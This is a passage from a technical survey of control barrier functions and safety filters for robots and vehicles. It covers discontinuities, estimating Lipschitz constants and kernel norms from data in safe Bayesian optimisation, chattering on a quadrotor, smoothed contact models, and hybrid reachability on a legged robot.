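where |x| is the distance from the origin. The plan has two steps and must end at the origin, and its cost is the sum of the squared distances along the way.

- If x₁ is not zero, the only valid plan is u = 1 followed by u = 0. It leads first to (0, |x|) and then to the origin.
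- If x₁ is zero, u = 0 leads to the origin in one step.

From (1, 1), the machine moves to (0, 1.41) and then to (0, 0), while the value function falls from 4 to 2 to 0. If a disturbance adds a billionth to x₁ after every step, the machine instead arrives at (0.000000001, 1.41), where x₁ is not zero, so the controller chooses u = 1 again. Every later state is also 1.41 from the origin. The value function jumps from 2 to 4 as soon as x₁ leaves zero, so even the smallest disturbance to x₁ keeps it from decreasing.

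Adding one more step to the plan makes the value function continuous for this system. The controller can then start with an action close to u = 0, which brings the machine almost to the origin, and still have two steps left to finish.

A jump in the value function is not always harmful. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, analyse a system in which the input u moves one state variable and u³ moves the other. The value function jumps along a curve that runs all the way to the target. The controller still tolerates small disturbances, because one step takes the system from any state into a region that the curve does not cross. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, makes the general point that neither the value function nor the controller has to be continuous.

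This is less reassuring for safety filters than it seems. The proof in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) replaces hard limits on the state with penalties, but safety filters are meant to enforce hard limits. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) keeps both the hard limits and a continuous value function, but it checks the limits on a linear model and requires the allowed states to form a convex shape with flat faces, which excludes the free space around an obstacle.

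### Left or right of an obstacle

Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, imagines a dog that can go around either end of a wall to reach a cat on the other side. If the dog's direction depends only on its position, there must be places where a tiny change of position switches it from left to right. By a theorem of John Milnor, the region from which a smooth rule leads to a target has the same shape as the whole plane. The space around an obstacle has a hole and the plane does not, so no smooth rule can lead to the target from every point in that space.

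In *Hybrid MPC*, Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues show how measurement errors affect a vehicle near the dividing line. If the vehicle is just left of the line but its sensors place it just to the right, it steers right, back towards the line. For any rule based only on the measured position, some sequence of errors smaller than one step keeps the vehicle within one step of the line, so it stalls in front of the obstacle or hits it.

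The distance travelled in one step is the speed times the sampling period. At 1 m/s, errors below 10 cm are enough to cause this problem at ten decisions per second, and errors below 1 cm are enough at a hundred. Faster sampling therefore makes the problem worse, even though it reduces the margin that a barrier filter needs between samples.

This is a worst case, because the error has to change sides whenever the vehicle does. Random noise is more likely to delay the vehicle than to trap it. The vehicle also has to choose a side only if it must get past the obstacle. If the filter always keeps enough room to stop, with an allowance for sensor error, the vehicle stalls instead of colliding.

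Sontag's remedy is to keep to the chosen direction for a minimum time, until the vehicle is further from the line than the largest possible error. This requires a bound on the error, and the vehicle ignores new measurements in the meantime. Tuna and colleagues instead give the controller a memory, so that it measures at every step but keeps its old plan as long as that plan's objective value is at most μ times that of the best new plan. With μ = 1.2, the vehicle may follow a plan up to 20% worse than the best new one, but it still reacts when an obstacle makes the old plan much worse. They call their findings preliminary and had not yet determined the drawbacks.

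### When the safe set survives

A filter without a Lipschitz constant can still keep the machine safe. For filters that are continuous but allow several trajectories from one state, Mestres and colleagues require the barrier condition to hold a little way outside the safe set as well as inside it. Outside, h is negative and so is α(h), so the condition forces h to rise. Every trajectory that starts in the safe set then stays there. The escape built on Robinson's problem violates this condition because u₄ is positive just outside the edge and moves the state further out. Meeting the stronger condition requires suitable actions to exist outside the safe set too.

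If the output jumps, the equations may have no solution in the ordinary sense. This can happen on the line where a filter switches, if each side pushes the state back towards the other. Aleksei Filippov's definition of a solution, which describes infinitely fast switching, allows the velocity at a jump to be any weighted average of the velocities nearby. A real filter switches at most once per sampling period, which produces the kind of chattering that experimenters have measured on a quadrotor.

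Filippov solutions exist if, around each state, actions of bounded size satisfy the constraints. These solutions stay in the safe set if, just outside it, none of the averaged velocities decreases h. This is easy to satisfy when h is differentiable, because the barrier condition is then linear in the velocity. If the velocities on both sides of a jump meet the condition, their average does too.

A kink in h can break this argument. Suppose two walls meet in a corner and the safe states (p, q) are those with p ≥ |q|. The function h = p − |q| measures the clearance from the nearer wall, and the filter checks only that wall.

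- When q is positive, the machine moves with velocity (−1, −1), parallel to the nearer wall, so h stays constant.
- When q is negative, it moves with velocity (−1, 1), parallel to the other wall, and h again stays constant.

Both velocities pass the check. On the line q = 0, however, they average to (−1, 0), and the machine slides into the corner and out of the safe set. For a machine that starts at (1, 0.5), h stays at 0.5 for half a second, then falls to 0 over the next half second. If the filter checks both walls near the corner, the average has to meet both conditions, and the machine slows down before it reaches the corner.

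Sontag reports a related result for controllers that steer a machine to a target. Such a controller can be made to tolerate small measurement errors exactly when there is a differentiable function whose value some action can always decrease. The controller itself may be discontinuous. The important property in both settings is the smoothness of the function that certifies progress or safety, and a designer can often choose that function.

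### Smoother filters and their price

One way to choose it is to replace the smallest of several margins by a smooth approximation that is never larger:

h = −(1/κ) · ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κhₙ)).

This smoothing removes the kink at the corner but shrinks the safe set. With ten obstacles and κ = 10 per metre, h can be up to 23 cm below the true smallest margin. A larger κ shrinks the set less but makes the bend sharper.

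The filter's formula can be smoothed as well. Let c be the amount by which the proposed action meets the barrier condition, and suppose one unit of action raises h by one unit per second. The usual filter adds max(0, −c) to the action, which has a kink at c = 0. A smooth alternative adds

(−c + √(c² + σ)) / 2

for some small positive σ. This is always slightly more than the usual correction, so the condition still holds. With σ = 0.04, the filter adds 0.1 when the proposal only just meets the condition and 0.01 when c = 1. It therefore changes every action a little, including safe ones. The formula also handles only one constraint and ignores the limits of the motor. Mestres and colleagues mention smooth formulas of this general type, which go back to one that Sontag devised for stabilising a machine.

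*A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) lets a predictive controller plan from a state slightly different from the measured one, but penalizes the difference. This makes the value function continuous. In the paper's linear example, the average computing time rose only from 3.73 to 3.98 milliseconds. However, the basic version no longer guarantees that the machine respects its limits. Designers can restore this guarantee for disturbances up to a chosen size by adding margins, as in other robust methods.

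A designer can also limit how fast the action may change, which makes the output Lipschitz in time whatever the optimiser does. The filter then has to act earlier. If the braking of the 20 m/s car can increase by at most 40 m/s² per second, the brakes take 0.2 s to reach full force, which adds about 2 m to the stopping distance, as much as a 0.1 s reaction delay.

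## Whether data can confirm a smoothness bound

Many of the guarantees above require the assumed Lipschitz constant L to be at least as large as the true one. Otherwise, the theorem is still correct but no longer applies to the machine. For the car approaching a parked van, L comes from physics, since the gap cannot close faster than the car can drive. Sometimes it comes from an expert, such as an engineer who has tuned many similar motors and knows how sharply they respond. When neither source is available, as with the error of a learned model, designers use data.

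### Samples bound the constant from below

The obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two samples:

L̂ = max |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| / |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

Without measurement noise, no such slope can exceed L, so the estimate is never too high, but it can be too low by any amount. For example, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 might be zero except for a triangular bump, 0.02 wide and 0.5 high, centred at 0.35. The sides of the bump have slope 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. Sampling the function every 0.1 gives only zeros, so the estimate is also zero.

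If a step of height 1 between two samples 0.1 apart replaces the bump, the estimate is 1 / 0.1 = 10, although no finite constant exists. Sampling every 0.01 raises the estimate to 100, and sampling every 0.001 raises it to 1,000. An estimate that keeps growing as the spacing shrinks suggests a jump, but the growth appears only if the finer samples cover the location of the jump.

Data can therefore refute a proposed L, since one pair of samples with a slope above L is enough, but cannot confirm it. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that samples give only a lower confidence bound on L unless they cover every point. *On the Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Inference of the L2-gain* (2020) proves a similar result for the most that a system can amplify its input signal. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no method with a fixed number of samples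 gives a close over-estimate for every Lipschitz system. Knowing L makes such an estimate possible, but L is the unknown here.

The same circularity affects the question of how many samples are enough. A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives the chance that n random samples from a cube with sides δ and p dimensions hit a bump of height ε, if the slope is at most L:

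1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ.

Each sample has a 2% chance of landing on the bump above, so 149 samples find it with 95% probability. For a bump of the same height and slope, the same probability takes about 374,000 samples in three dimensions and about 47 billion in six. Calculating these numbers already requires assuming that the slope is at most 50, because a steeper bump of the same height is narrower and takes more samples to find.

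### The kernel norm

Many learning methods use another smoothness number in place of L. They rely on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from samples. Each prediction μ(x) comes with an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near the samples and larger away from them. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how closely the values at two points are related. Weighted copies of the kernel add up to functions of the form

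f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ),

and the kernel norm of such a function is defined by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

These sums and their limits form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), so researchers call this number the RKHS norm. It is large for functions that take large values or change quickly.

A bound B on a function's RKHS norm often implies a Lipschitz constant. For the common bell-shaped kernel exp(−|x − x′|²/2ℓ²), the constant is at most B/ℓ, which is 100 for B = 10 and ℓ = 0.1. But a Lipschitz constant does not guarantee a finite norm. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists its norm on the interval from −1 to 1 as 1.53 for a rough kernel but infinite for two smoother ones, because of the kink at 0. A function that jumps has no finite norm for any continuous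 kernel.

Samples also give only a lower bound on this norm. The smallest-norm function in the space that passes through the samples is easy to compute, and the true function's norm is at least as large. With the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), the triangular bump has a norm of about 5, but it is zero at all eleven sample points, so the smallest-norm function through them is zero everywhere and the lower bound is 0.

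If B is correct and the measurement noise behaves as assumed, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true function stays within μ(x) ± βσ(x) at every point and after every new sample. The factor β is B plus a term that grows with the noise, the data and the required confidence. Such a band can bound a learned model's error, as the confidence map does in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter.

### When practitioners guess the norm

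SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses this band to tune machines safely. It searches for the best setting, such as the gains of a controller, by trying settings on the real machine, but it must never try one whose performance falls below a threshold h. It starts from settings known to be safe and adds a new one if the lower edge of the band at some safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two settings, is at least h. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robots and deep brain stimulation.

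Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) object in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that nobody knows how to derive B from realistic knowledge of a machine. Every implementation they know of replaces the formula for β with a heuristic, often a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4, and so loses the guarantee.

To see whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 samples from each. With β = 2, the function left the band at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets on average, though this number varied widely between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. "Performance" in the table is the share of the possible improvement over the threshold that the algorithm achieved.

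| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Computed β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Computed β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Computed β, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz-only version | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

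The computed β was supposed to keep unsafe runs below 1%. When B was too low, the average rate still met that target, but the guarantee applies to each function separately, and the rate on the worst one was 13 times too high. Choosing a very large B to be safe can prevent runs from starting, which happened to two in three runs at twice the correct value. The correct B does not help if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made the kernel four times too wide, roughly a tenth of the runs became unsafe. None of these functions contained a jump, so wrong constants alone caused the failures.

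Recent work still assumes that the norm is known. One example is *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), which extends SafeOpt to other kinds of noise.

### A version that needs only L

The last row of the table is Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization). It needs L and a bound E on the measurement noise, but no kernel norm. After measuring a value y at setting x, it adds every setting x′ for which

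y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.

With h = 0, y = 1, E = 0.1 and L = 3, every setting within 0.3 of x is safe, because the true value at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most L times the distance. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor choice of β can slow the search without making it unsafe. But LoSBO gives up SafeOpt's proof that the search will find the best setting it can reach safely.

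If the true L is 6, the performance at a distance of 0.3 can be as low as 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9, which is below the threshold. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L and the noise bound are unknown too, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues favor L because engineers can interpret it as a limit on how fast a familiar quantity changes. They agree that a user cannot estimate L beforehand, since every sample used to estimate it would already have to be safe. In their own experiments, they computed L by evaluating the test function on a fine grid, including unsafe settings, and adding 10%. The zeros in the last row therefore show that LoSBO is safe when L is right, but not how often a user would get L right.

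An example from Tokmak and colleagues suggests that confirming a smoothness bound from data can be difficult. A system multiplies its deviation from the target by a factor a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the deviation shrinks to less than a twenty-thousandth of its initial size if a = 0.9999 but grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. Performance changes most sharply at and beyond the edge of the safe region, where a careful experimenter takes no samples, so an estimate of L from safe settings alone is likely to be too low.

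### Estimating the steepest slope

Several methods use the sampled slopes to estimate how steep the unsampled ones can be. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) borrow a technique that hydrologists use to estimate extreme floods from yearly maxima. They draw many batches of random pairs, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has an upper end point, and their estimate of L is that end point plus an allowance for the uncertainty of the fit.

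They apply this to the error of a learned model. If every point in a region lies within distance b of some training point, and the error at the training points is at most e, the error anywhere in the region is at most L·b + e. For a simulated quadrotor, a million extra samples gave an end point of 0.205 and an allowance of 0.011. The quadrotor then followed 500 different plans around obstacles without colliding. The full guarantee needs three such constants, each correct with probability 97.5%, so it holds with probability about 93%.

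That probability is valid only if the samples are independent, the system is deterministic, and the maxima pass a statistical test of whether the distribution fits. Even then, it is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. If every sample misses a narrow bump, the maxima reflect only the smooth remainder of the function and can easily pass the test.

CLEVER, a related method for neural networks, samples gradients instead of pairs. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), it fits the same kind of distribution to the largest gradients near an input, then calculates how far the input can move before the network's answer might change. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that this distance can be too large when gradient measurements miss the network's steepness. In the extreme case of the step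 function, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the step, so random gradient samples give an estimate of 0, which is even worse than the 10 from pairs. CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, but a user who has only samples cannot check whether a function is Lipschitz.

Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, fit a smooth density to all the sampled slopes and take the point where its upper tail nearly vanishes as their estimate. On five test functions, the estimate exceeded the true constant in every run, even with 100 samples. For |cos(πx)|, whose constant is 3.14, it averaged 3.36. Their theory assumes that the function is twice differentiable and that the region spanned by the samples includes the steepest part. The number of samples the theory requires rises quickly with dimension, and in three dimensions,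 halving the permitted shortfall takes about 32 times as many.

Noise causes the opposite error, because slightly different noise in two nearby samples can make the estimated slope far too large. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) corrects for this by subtracting twice the largest possible output noise from each difference and adding twice the largest input error to each distance. The correction also hides any jump smaller than twice the largest possible output noise.

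They then use a result from learning theory to argue that with at least (1/ε) ln(1/δ) samples, the estimate is close to the true constant with probability above 1 − δ. With ε and δ both at 0.01, that is 461 samples. But the result limits only the share of pairs that are steeper than the estimate, not how much steeper they are. For the triangular bump, only about 1% of random pairs have a slope above 2, so an estimate of 2 would meet the 1% standard even though the true constant is 50.

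### Estimating the norm

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the kernel norm instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that pass through the samples, up to noise, and calculates the norm of each. It may discard nearly 80 of the largest norms, and it uses the largest remaining one as B. Their settings give 99% confidence that B is large enough with probability at least 90%. In a test on 200 functions, B was too low for two.

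This guarantee depends on the assumption that the norm of the real function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the real function is fixed and that nobody has access to the distribution that produced it, so the assumption is in effect a prior belief about which functions occur in practice. The 200 test functions were random sums of kernels, much like those the algorithm generates, so the test favoured the algorithm. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum controller over 30 trials, none of them unsafe, which is encouraging, but 30 trials are too few to check a 90% guarantee.

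As samples become denser, the smallest norm of any function that fits them rises towards the true norm. For functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory predicts how fast the gap closes. Wenzel and colleagues use this to estimate the true norm by fitting a curve to the squared norms at several sample spacings and extending it to spacing zero. For sin(2πx) with one kernel, this gave 21.190, and the true norm is 21.192. A second version of the method, which aims for an upper bound, fell below the true norm in one of the 16 cases with a known answer, by about 0.002%.

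To reach this accuracy, they used up to 513 samples in one dimension and 6,561 in two, all free of noise and from places where sampling was safe. This suits a designer who wants to replace a slow controller with a fast approximation, because the slow controller can be evaluated on a computer at any state, but it doesn't suit a robot that learns by trial. Wenzel and colleagues call the method "to some extent heuristic", because the theory describes ever denser samples and any real data set is finite. They also note that if the function lies outside the kernel's space, as a step does, the norms grow without bound, which is easy to detect. As with the slopes, this growth appears only if the samples are dense enough around the step.

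### A jump that nobody has sampled

Each of these methods adds an assumption about how unsampled points relate to sampled ones, such as a distribution of slopes, a population of similar functions or a rate of convergence. A jump that does not appear in the data can violate any of these assumptions.

Samples can support a weaker claim without a smoothness assumption. If none of n independent samples lands in the region where a jump would show, then with 95% confidence the probability of landing there is less than about 3/n. For 3,000 samples, this limit is 0.1%. A filter that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and at that rate an average of 36 of them would fall in the region. The limit applies only if the machine meets the same mix of situations in use as it did during sampling. A new controller, a new road or an attacker can change that mix.

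The 3/n rule limits how often a jump occurs but not how large it is, and a safety margin depends on the size. A limit on the size has to come from knowledge about the world. If an engineer can establish that a car can brake at 2 m/s² or more on every surface along its route, the filter can reserve the 75 m needed for a change from dry asphalt to ice, even if the car has never driven on ice.

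## Simulations and robot tests with sampling, contact and mode changes

A barrier filter can fail even when its designer knows the model and all its constants. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran one at 1,000 Hz on a smooth linear model, and the simulated system still left its safe set.

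### Chattering on a smooth model

The model, which they fitted to flight data from a quadrotor, has a position x₁, a velocity x₂ and a thrust input u:

ẋ₁ = x₂

ẋ₂ = −0.09x₁ + 0.10x₂ + 18.09u

The safe set is the ellipse where h = 1 − 1.31x₁² − 4x₂² is at least zero. The input u affects the rate of change of h through the term −144.72 · x₂ · u, which is zero when the velocity x₂ is zero. Thrust still changes the velocity then, but it has no immediate effect on h because h depends on the square of the velocity. At zero velocity inside the safe set, every action therefore meets the barrier condition. The filter passes whatever the controller proposes, and the machine holds that action for a full sampling period.

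Close to these states, the filter can also overreact. At x₁ = −0.88, just outside the edge at −0.874, the condition requires u to be at least about 1 if the machine's velocity is −0.0001, and at most about −1 if it is +0.0001. Holding u = 1 for a millisecond changes the velocity by 0.018, which is 180 times the original speed. In the simulation, the controller always proposed −0.1, but the filter's output ranged from −3.20 to 2.04.

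Faster sampling reduces the effect, which would disappear if the filter could update its action continuously. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) calls a filter inactive in states where the input term is exactly zero and effectively inactive where it is small. A designer can find these states by hand for a two-variable model, but Brunke and colleagues warn that this can be infeasible for machines with many state variables.

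They saw the same behaviour on a real quadrotor, a 33-gram Crazyflie that could move only up and down. The controller commanded 5% less thrust than hovering needs, and the filter was supposed to stop the quadrotor from sinking to the floor. The filter updated its output only once every 0.167 s. When the quadrotor slowed down near the edge of the safe set, the filter's output swung rapidly between 14% below hovering thrust and 37% above it, and the quadrotor left the set. It did not crash by leaving the set, whose lowest point is about 25 cm above the floor. But chattering can damage even a machine that stays safe. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists worn gearboxes, overheating and structural resonance among its effects on robots.

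### Three repairs

Brunke and colleagues tested three ways to prevent this. The cheapest keeps the safe set and changes what the filter minimises. If c is the factor that multiplies u in the rate of change of h, the filter minimises

½ · |u − u_proposed|² + (r / 2c²) · |u − u_backup|²,

where u_backup comes from a controller known to be safe. As c shrinks, the backup counts for more. With r = 1 and no constraint in the way, it makes up about a third of the result at a velocity of 0.01 and 98% at 0.001. This removed the chattering in simulation. On the quadrotor, where the backup was to hover, it cut the swings to between 0.16% of the weight below hovering thrust and 2% above, and the quadrotor stayed in the safe set. The backup must be able to bring the machine out of the problematic region, or the filter will go on using it forever.

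The paper's next repair rotates the ellipse by 30 degrees, which moves the states with c = 0 to a region where the controller's own actions do no harm. Neither test produced chattering or a violation. The designer has to know where those states are and check that the rotated function is still a valid barrier function.

The last repair replaces the ellipse with a polygon inside it. Each side has its own barrier function with a constant slope, so the designer can choose slopes for which c is never zero. Seven sides were enough in simulation and five on the quadrotor. The chattering stopped, although the quadrotor briefly left the polygon while staying inside the original ellipse. Brunke and colleagues suspect that model error or the long sampling period caused this. The polygon also excludes a large part of the original safe set.

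*The Space-Time Transform* simulates a case in which smoothing the measurements before they reach the filter removes the control input from the safety condition, because the input affects the smoothed margin too indirectly. Smoothing stopped the chattering, but no run stayed safe, and the simulated machine ended up 176 m beyond the boundary on average. The paper instead proposes a barrier function with memory, which produces smooth control but can add delay. One version was safe in only 92% of runs because it began its hardest braking too late.

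A filter that accounts for the delay between input and margin can work well on real hardware. The filter in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a full nonlinear model and a condition on the fourth derivative of the margin. It ran on board a quadrotor 250 times a second and steered the vehicle around nine cylinders in three flights. The filter had the exact position of every cylinder, and three flights are too few to reveal rare failures.

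*When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a barrier filter can keep h positive while other state variables grow without limit, even though they would have stayed bounded without the filter. For instance, a filter that keeps a balancing robot's wheels away from a wall may tip the robot over if h measures only the distance to the wall. Choi and colleagues derive conditions that a designer can check beforehand.

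### Contact

Rigid contact makes a robot's physical dynamics discontinuous. As a robot's finger approaches a box, the contact force is zero until the gap closes. Once they touch, the gap stays at zero and the force can take any value that keeps the finger out of the box, so the gap no longer determines the force. If the finger is still moving toward the box when they touch, its velocity also changes instantaneously. Real surfaces deform slightly, which spreads these changes over a short time, but that time is usually far too short for a filter to use.

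With φ for the gap and γ for the contact force, the rigid law is

φ ≥ 0, γ ≥ 0, γφ = 0.

The last equation requires one of the two to be zero at any time. Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, replace it with

γφ = κ,

where κ is a small positive number. The force is then κ/φ, a smooth function of the gap. With κ = 10⁻⁴, forces in newtons and gaps in metres, the force is 0.1 N at a gap of 1 mm and 0.25 N at 0.4 mm.

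This gives the force a Lipschitz constant as long as the force stays below some limit. At force γ, the slope of κ/φ has magnitude γ²/κ. At 0.25 N, that is 625 N/m for κ = 10⁻⁴ and 62,500 N/m for κ = 10⁻⁶. Reducing κ brings the model closer to rigid contact, where objects don't push on each other before they touch, but makes the slope steeper.

Lee and colleagues built a filter on this model to keep the contact force γ below a limit γ_max, as a robot must when it handles something fragile. The margin is h = γ_max − γ. At every step, the filter uses a linear approximation to predict how an action will change the next force. It then changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted margin at least 1 − α times the current margin.

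### Why less smoothing was not always safer

The first test of the filter used a simulated box that moves vertically on a flat surface, with a force limit of 0.25 N. Of four values of κ, only 10⁻⁴ kept the force within the limit. Both larger and smaller values led to violations.

The linear prediction became more accurate as κ fell, which explains the failure at large κ. But κ also affects where the filtered box ends up. Because the force γ equals κ/φ, halving κ halves the force only if the gap φ stays the same, and in practice the gap changes too. If the gap falls to 60% of its former size, the force falls to 83% of its former value. If the gap falls to 40%, the force rises to 125%. Lee and colleagues derive the general rule that reducing κ lowers the force only where the gap shrinks by a smaller proportion than κ does. Near the limit, the predicted margin can be so small that a slight underestimate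 of the force leads to a violation.

Lee and colleagues then tried 20 values of κ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ on four simulated systems. The box from the first test violated its limit in an intermediate band, nearly the reverse of its earlier result. A box tipped up on its edge was safe at small and large values but not near 10⁻⁴. As κ increased, the margin of a box pushed across a surface varied irregularly, while that of a hopping robot rose steadily. No simple rule for choosing κ fits these results, so they choose it by simulating many short runs near the force limit and comparing the predicted margins with the prediction errors.

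Even a well-chosen κ leaves some prediction error, so they add a reserve δ to the filter's condition:

predicted margin ≥ (1 − α) · current margin + δ.

If the filter never underestimates the force by more than δ, a system that starts within the limit stays within it. Both κ and δ were fixed before the final runs. The forces below are in newtons.

| System | Force limit | Peak force, no filter | Peak force, standard filter | Violation rate, standard filter | Peak force, with reserve |
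|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box on a surface | 0.25 | 0.3033 | 0.2502 | 34.5% | 0.2497 |
| Pushed box | 0.245 | 0.3249 | 0.2450 | 26.0% | 0.2450 |
| Tipped box | 0.9 | 1.0890 | 0.9026 | 5.3% | 0.8851 |
| Hopping robot | 1.3 | 1.4017 | 1.3117 | 3.3% | 1.2225 |

The reserve eliminated every violation. The standard filter exceeded the limit often, but always by less than 1%. The larger practical benefit may be that the tipped box and the hopping robot completed their tasks with the reserve but failed with the standard filter.

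The size of the reserve is estimated from samples, so it can be wrong, like any estimate from data. A reserve that covered 85% of the sampled errors was enough for the hopping robot, but the pushed box still violated its limit at that level and needed 90%.

The simulated machines also followed the smoothed contact law, which real boxes do not. To cover rigid contact, the filter needs a further reserve for the difference between the smoothed and rigid laws. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for this reserve but did not test it. The reserve is the effective mass, divided by the length of a time step, times the range of possible velocities after contact. For a 10-gram object, steps of 0.01 s and a range of 0.1 m/s, it is 0.1 N, or 40% of the limit in the first test. Steps of 0.001 s would raise it to 1 N, four times the limit, because the same impact is averaged over a shorter time.

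### Modes, guards and reset maps

A designer can also put the jumps into the model instead of smoothing them away. A hybrid system has three ingredients besides the usual state and action:

- Modes, such as standing and flying for a jumping robot. Each mode has its own dynamics.
- Guards, the conditions under which the system switches mode, such as a foot reaching the ground.
- Reset maps, which give the state x⁺ = R(x) immediately after a switch.

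A bouncing ball needs only one mode, in which it moves under gravity. The guard condition is met when the height is zero and the ball is moving down. If the ball keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce, the reset map changes the velocity from v to −0.8v and leaves the height unchanged.

When the car drives from dry asphalt onto ice, the reset map leaves its position and speed unchanged. But the car can't brake as hard in the icy mode, so each mode has its own safe set. If the model includes the ice's location, the filter can slow the car down before it gets there.

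### Reachability across mode changes

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) compute safe sets for such models. They distinguish controlled switches, which the controller may make, from forced switches, which happen when the state leaves the region where a mode is valid.

Each mode now has its own worst-case safety margin V for every state, and the computer works backwards in time with two operations per step:

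1. It updates V in each mode as if no switch were possible, using that mode's dynamics.
2. It then accounts for switches. Where mode i is valid, V becomes the best of staying in i and switching to any available mode j, with the value of a switch read off at the state R(x) after the reset. Where mode i is not valid, staying is not an option.

If nobody controls which forced switch occurs, the computer can use the worst one instead of the best. The reset can be any size because the method looks up the value after the whole reset. The random-jump certificates treat jumps in a similar way. Computing time grows with the square of the number of modes, as well as with the size of the grid. The result is approximate, and no algorithm can compute the exact set for every hybrid system.

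The filter built on V checks both switches and ordinary actions. When the controller proposes a switch, the filter looks up V at the resulting state. If V is negative there, the filter makes the safest available switch instead. It then handles the controller's ordinary action as a non-hybrid reachability filter would, overriding it only when V reaches zero.

Their Theorem 2 guarantees that a system that starts in the safe set stays there, whatever the controller proposes. If V is not negative now, then by definition at least one option keeps it from becoming negative, and the filter picks such an option whenever the controller does not. Between switches, the proof relies on an earlier result for filters that act in continuous time. The theorem assumes the exact V, but the implementation uses the grid approximation.

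Borquez and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations. In one, a 1 kg robot with a half-metre leg can push against the ground with up to 30 N in each direction but has no control in the air. Its controller ignored two obstacles too tall to step over. One version of the controller slid the robot along the ground, and another made it take low hops. The filter changed both motions into jumps that cleared the obstacles.

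The other simulation had a spacecraft whose thrusters run for 60 s once started and then need 300 s to cool down. Its controller did nothing, so the filter had to choose when to start the thrusters, accounting for the five minutes of uncontrolled drift that would follow. The spacecraft avoided all obstacles from both starting points shown. A lookup took less than 0.2 ms in either simulation because the demanding computation had been done in advance.

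### A four-legged robot on an obstacle course

The real-robot experiments used the same kind of computation for a planner instead of the filter. The planner computes the states from which the robot can reach a goal without hitting anything. Borquez and colleagues ran it on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, over a course with poles to weave through, a slope, a low overhang and slippery gravel. The modes were four gaits, one for each part of the course, including a crawl for the overhang.

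The planner's model has only four continuous variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Everything it leaves out, from slipping feet to errors in the leg controller, has to fit within a disturbance of at most 0.5 m/s. The computation took about seven hours on a laptop processor.

Before the hardware tests, they compared the planner with three others in simulation, with 100 runs at each level of disturbance. The table gives the share of runs that avoided all collisions, among those that reached the goal.

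| Planner | No disturbance | 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reachability | 100% | 99% | 81% |
| Predictive control | 99% | 84% | 48% |
| Predictive control with barrier constraints | 100% | 90% | 44% |
| Sampling-based planner | 2% | 17% | 15% |

The other planners planned at most 2.5 s ahead, and the barrier constraints were soft, so the optimiser could violate them when necessary. The reachability planner also collided, even though the disturbance of 0.4 m/s was below the bound of 0.5 m/s. Borquez and colleagues explain that the disturbance and the model's own errors can together exceed the bound. The collisions were shallow, with an average maximum depth of about 5 cm, which is within the error of a grid with 10 cm spacing.

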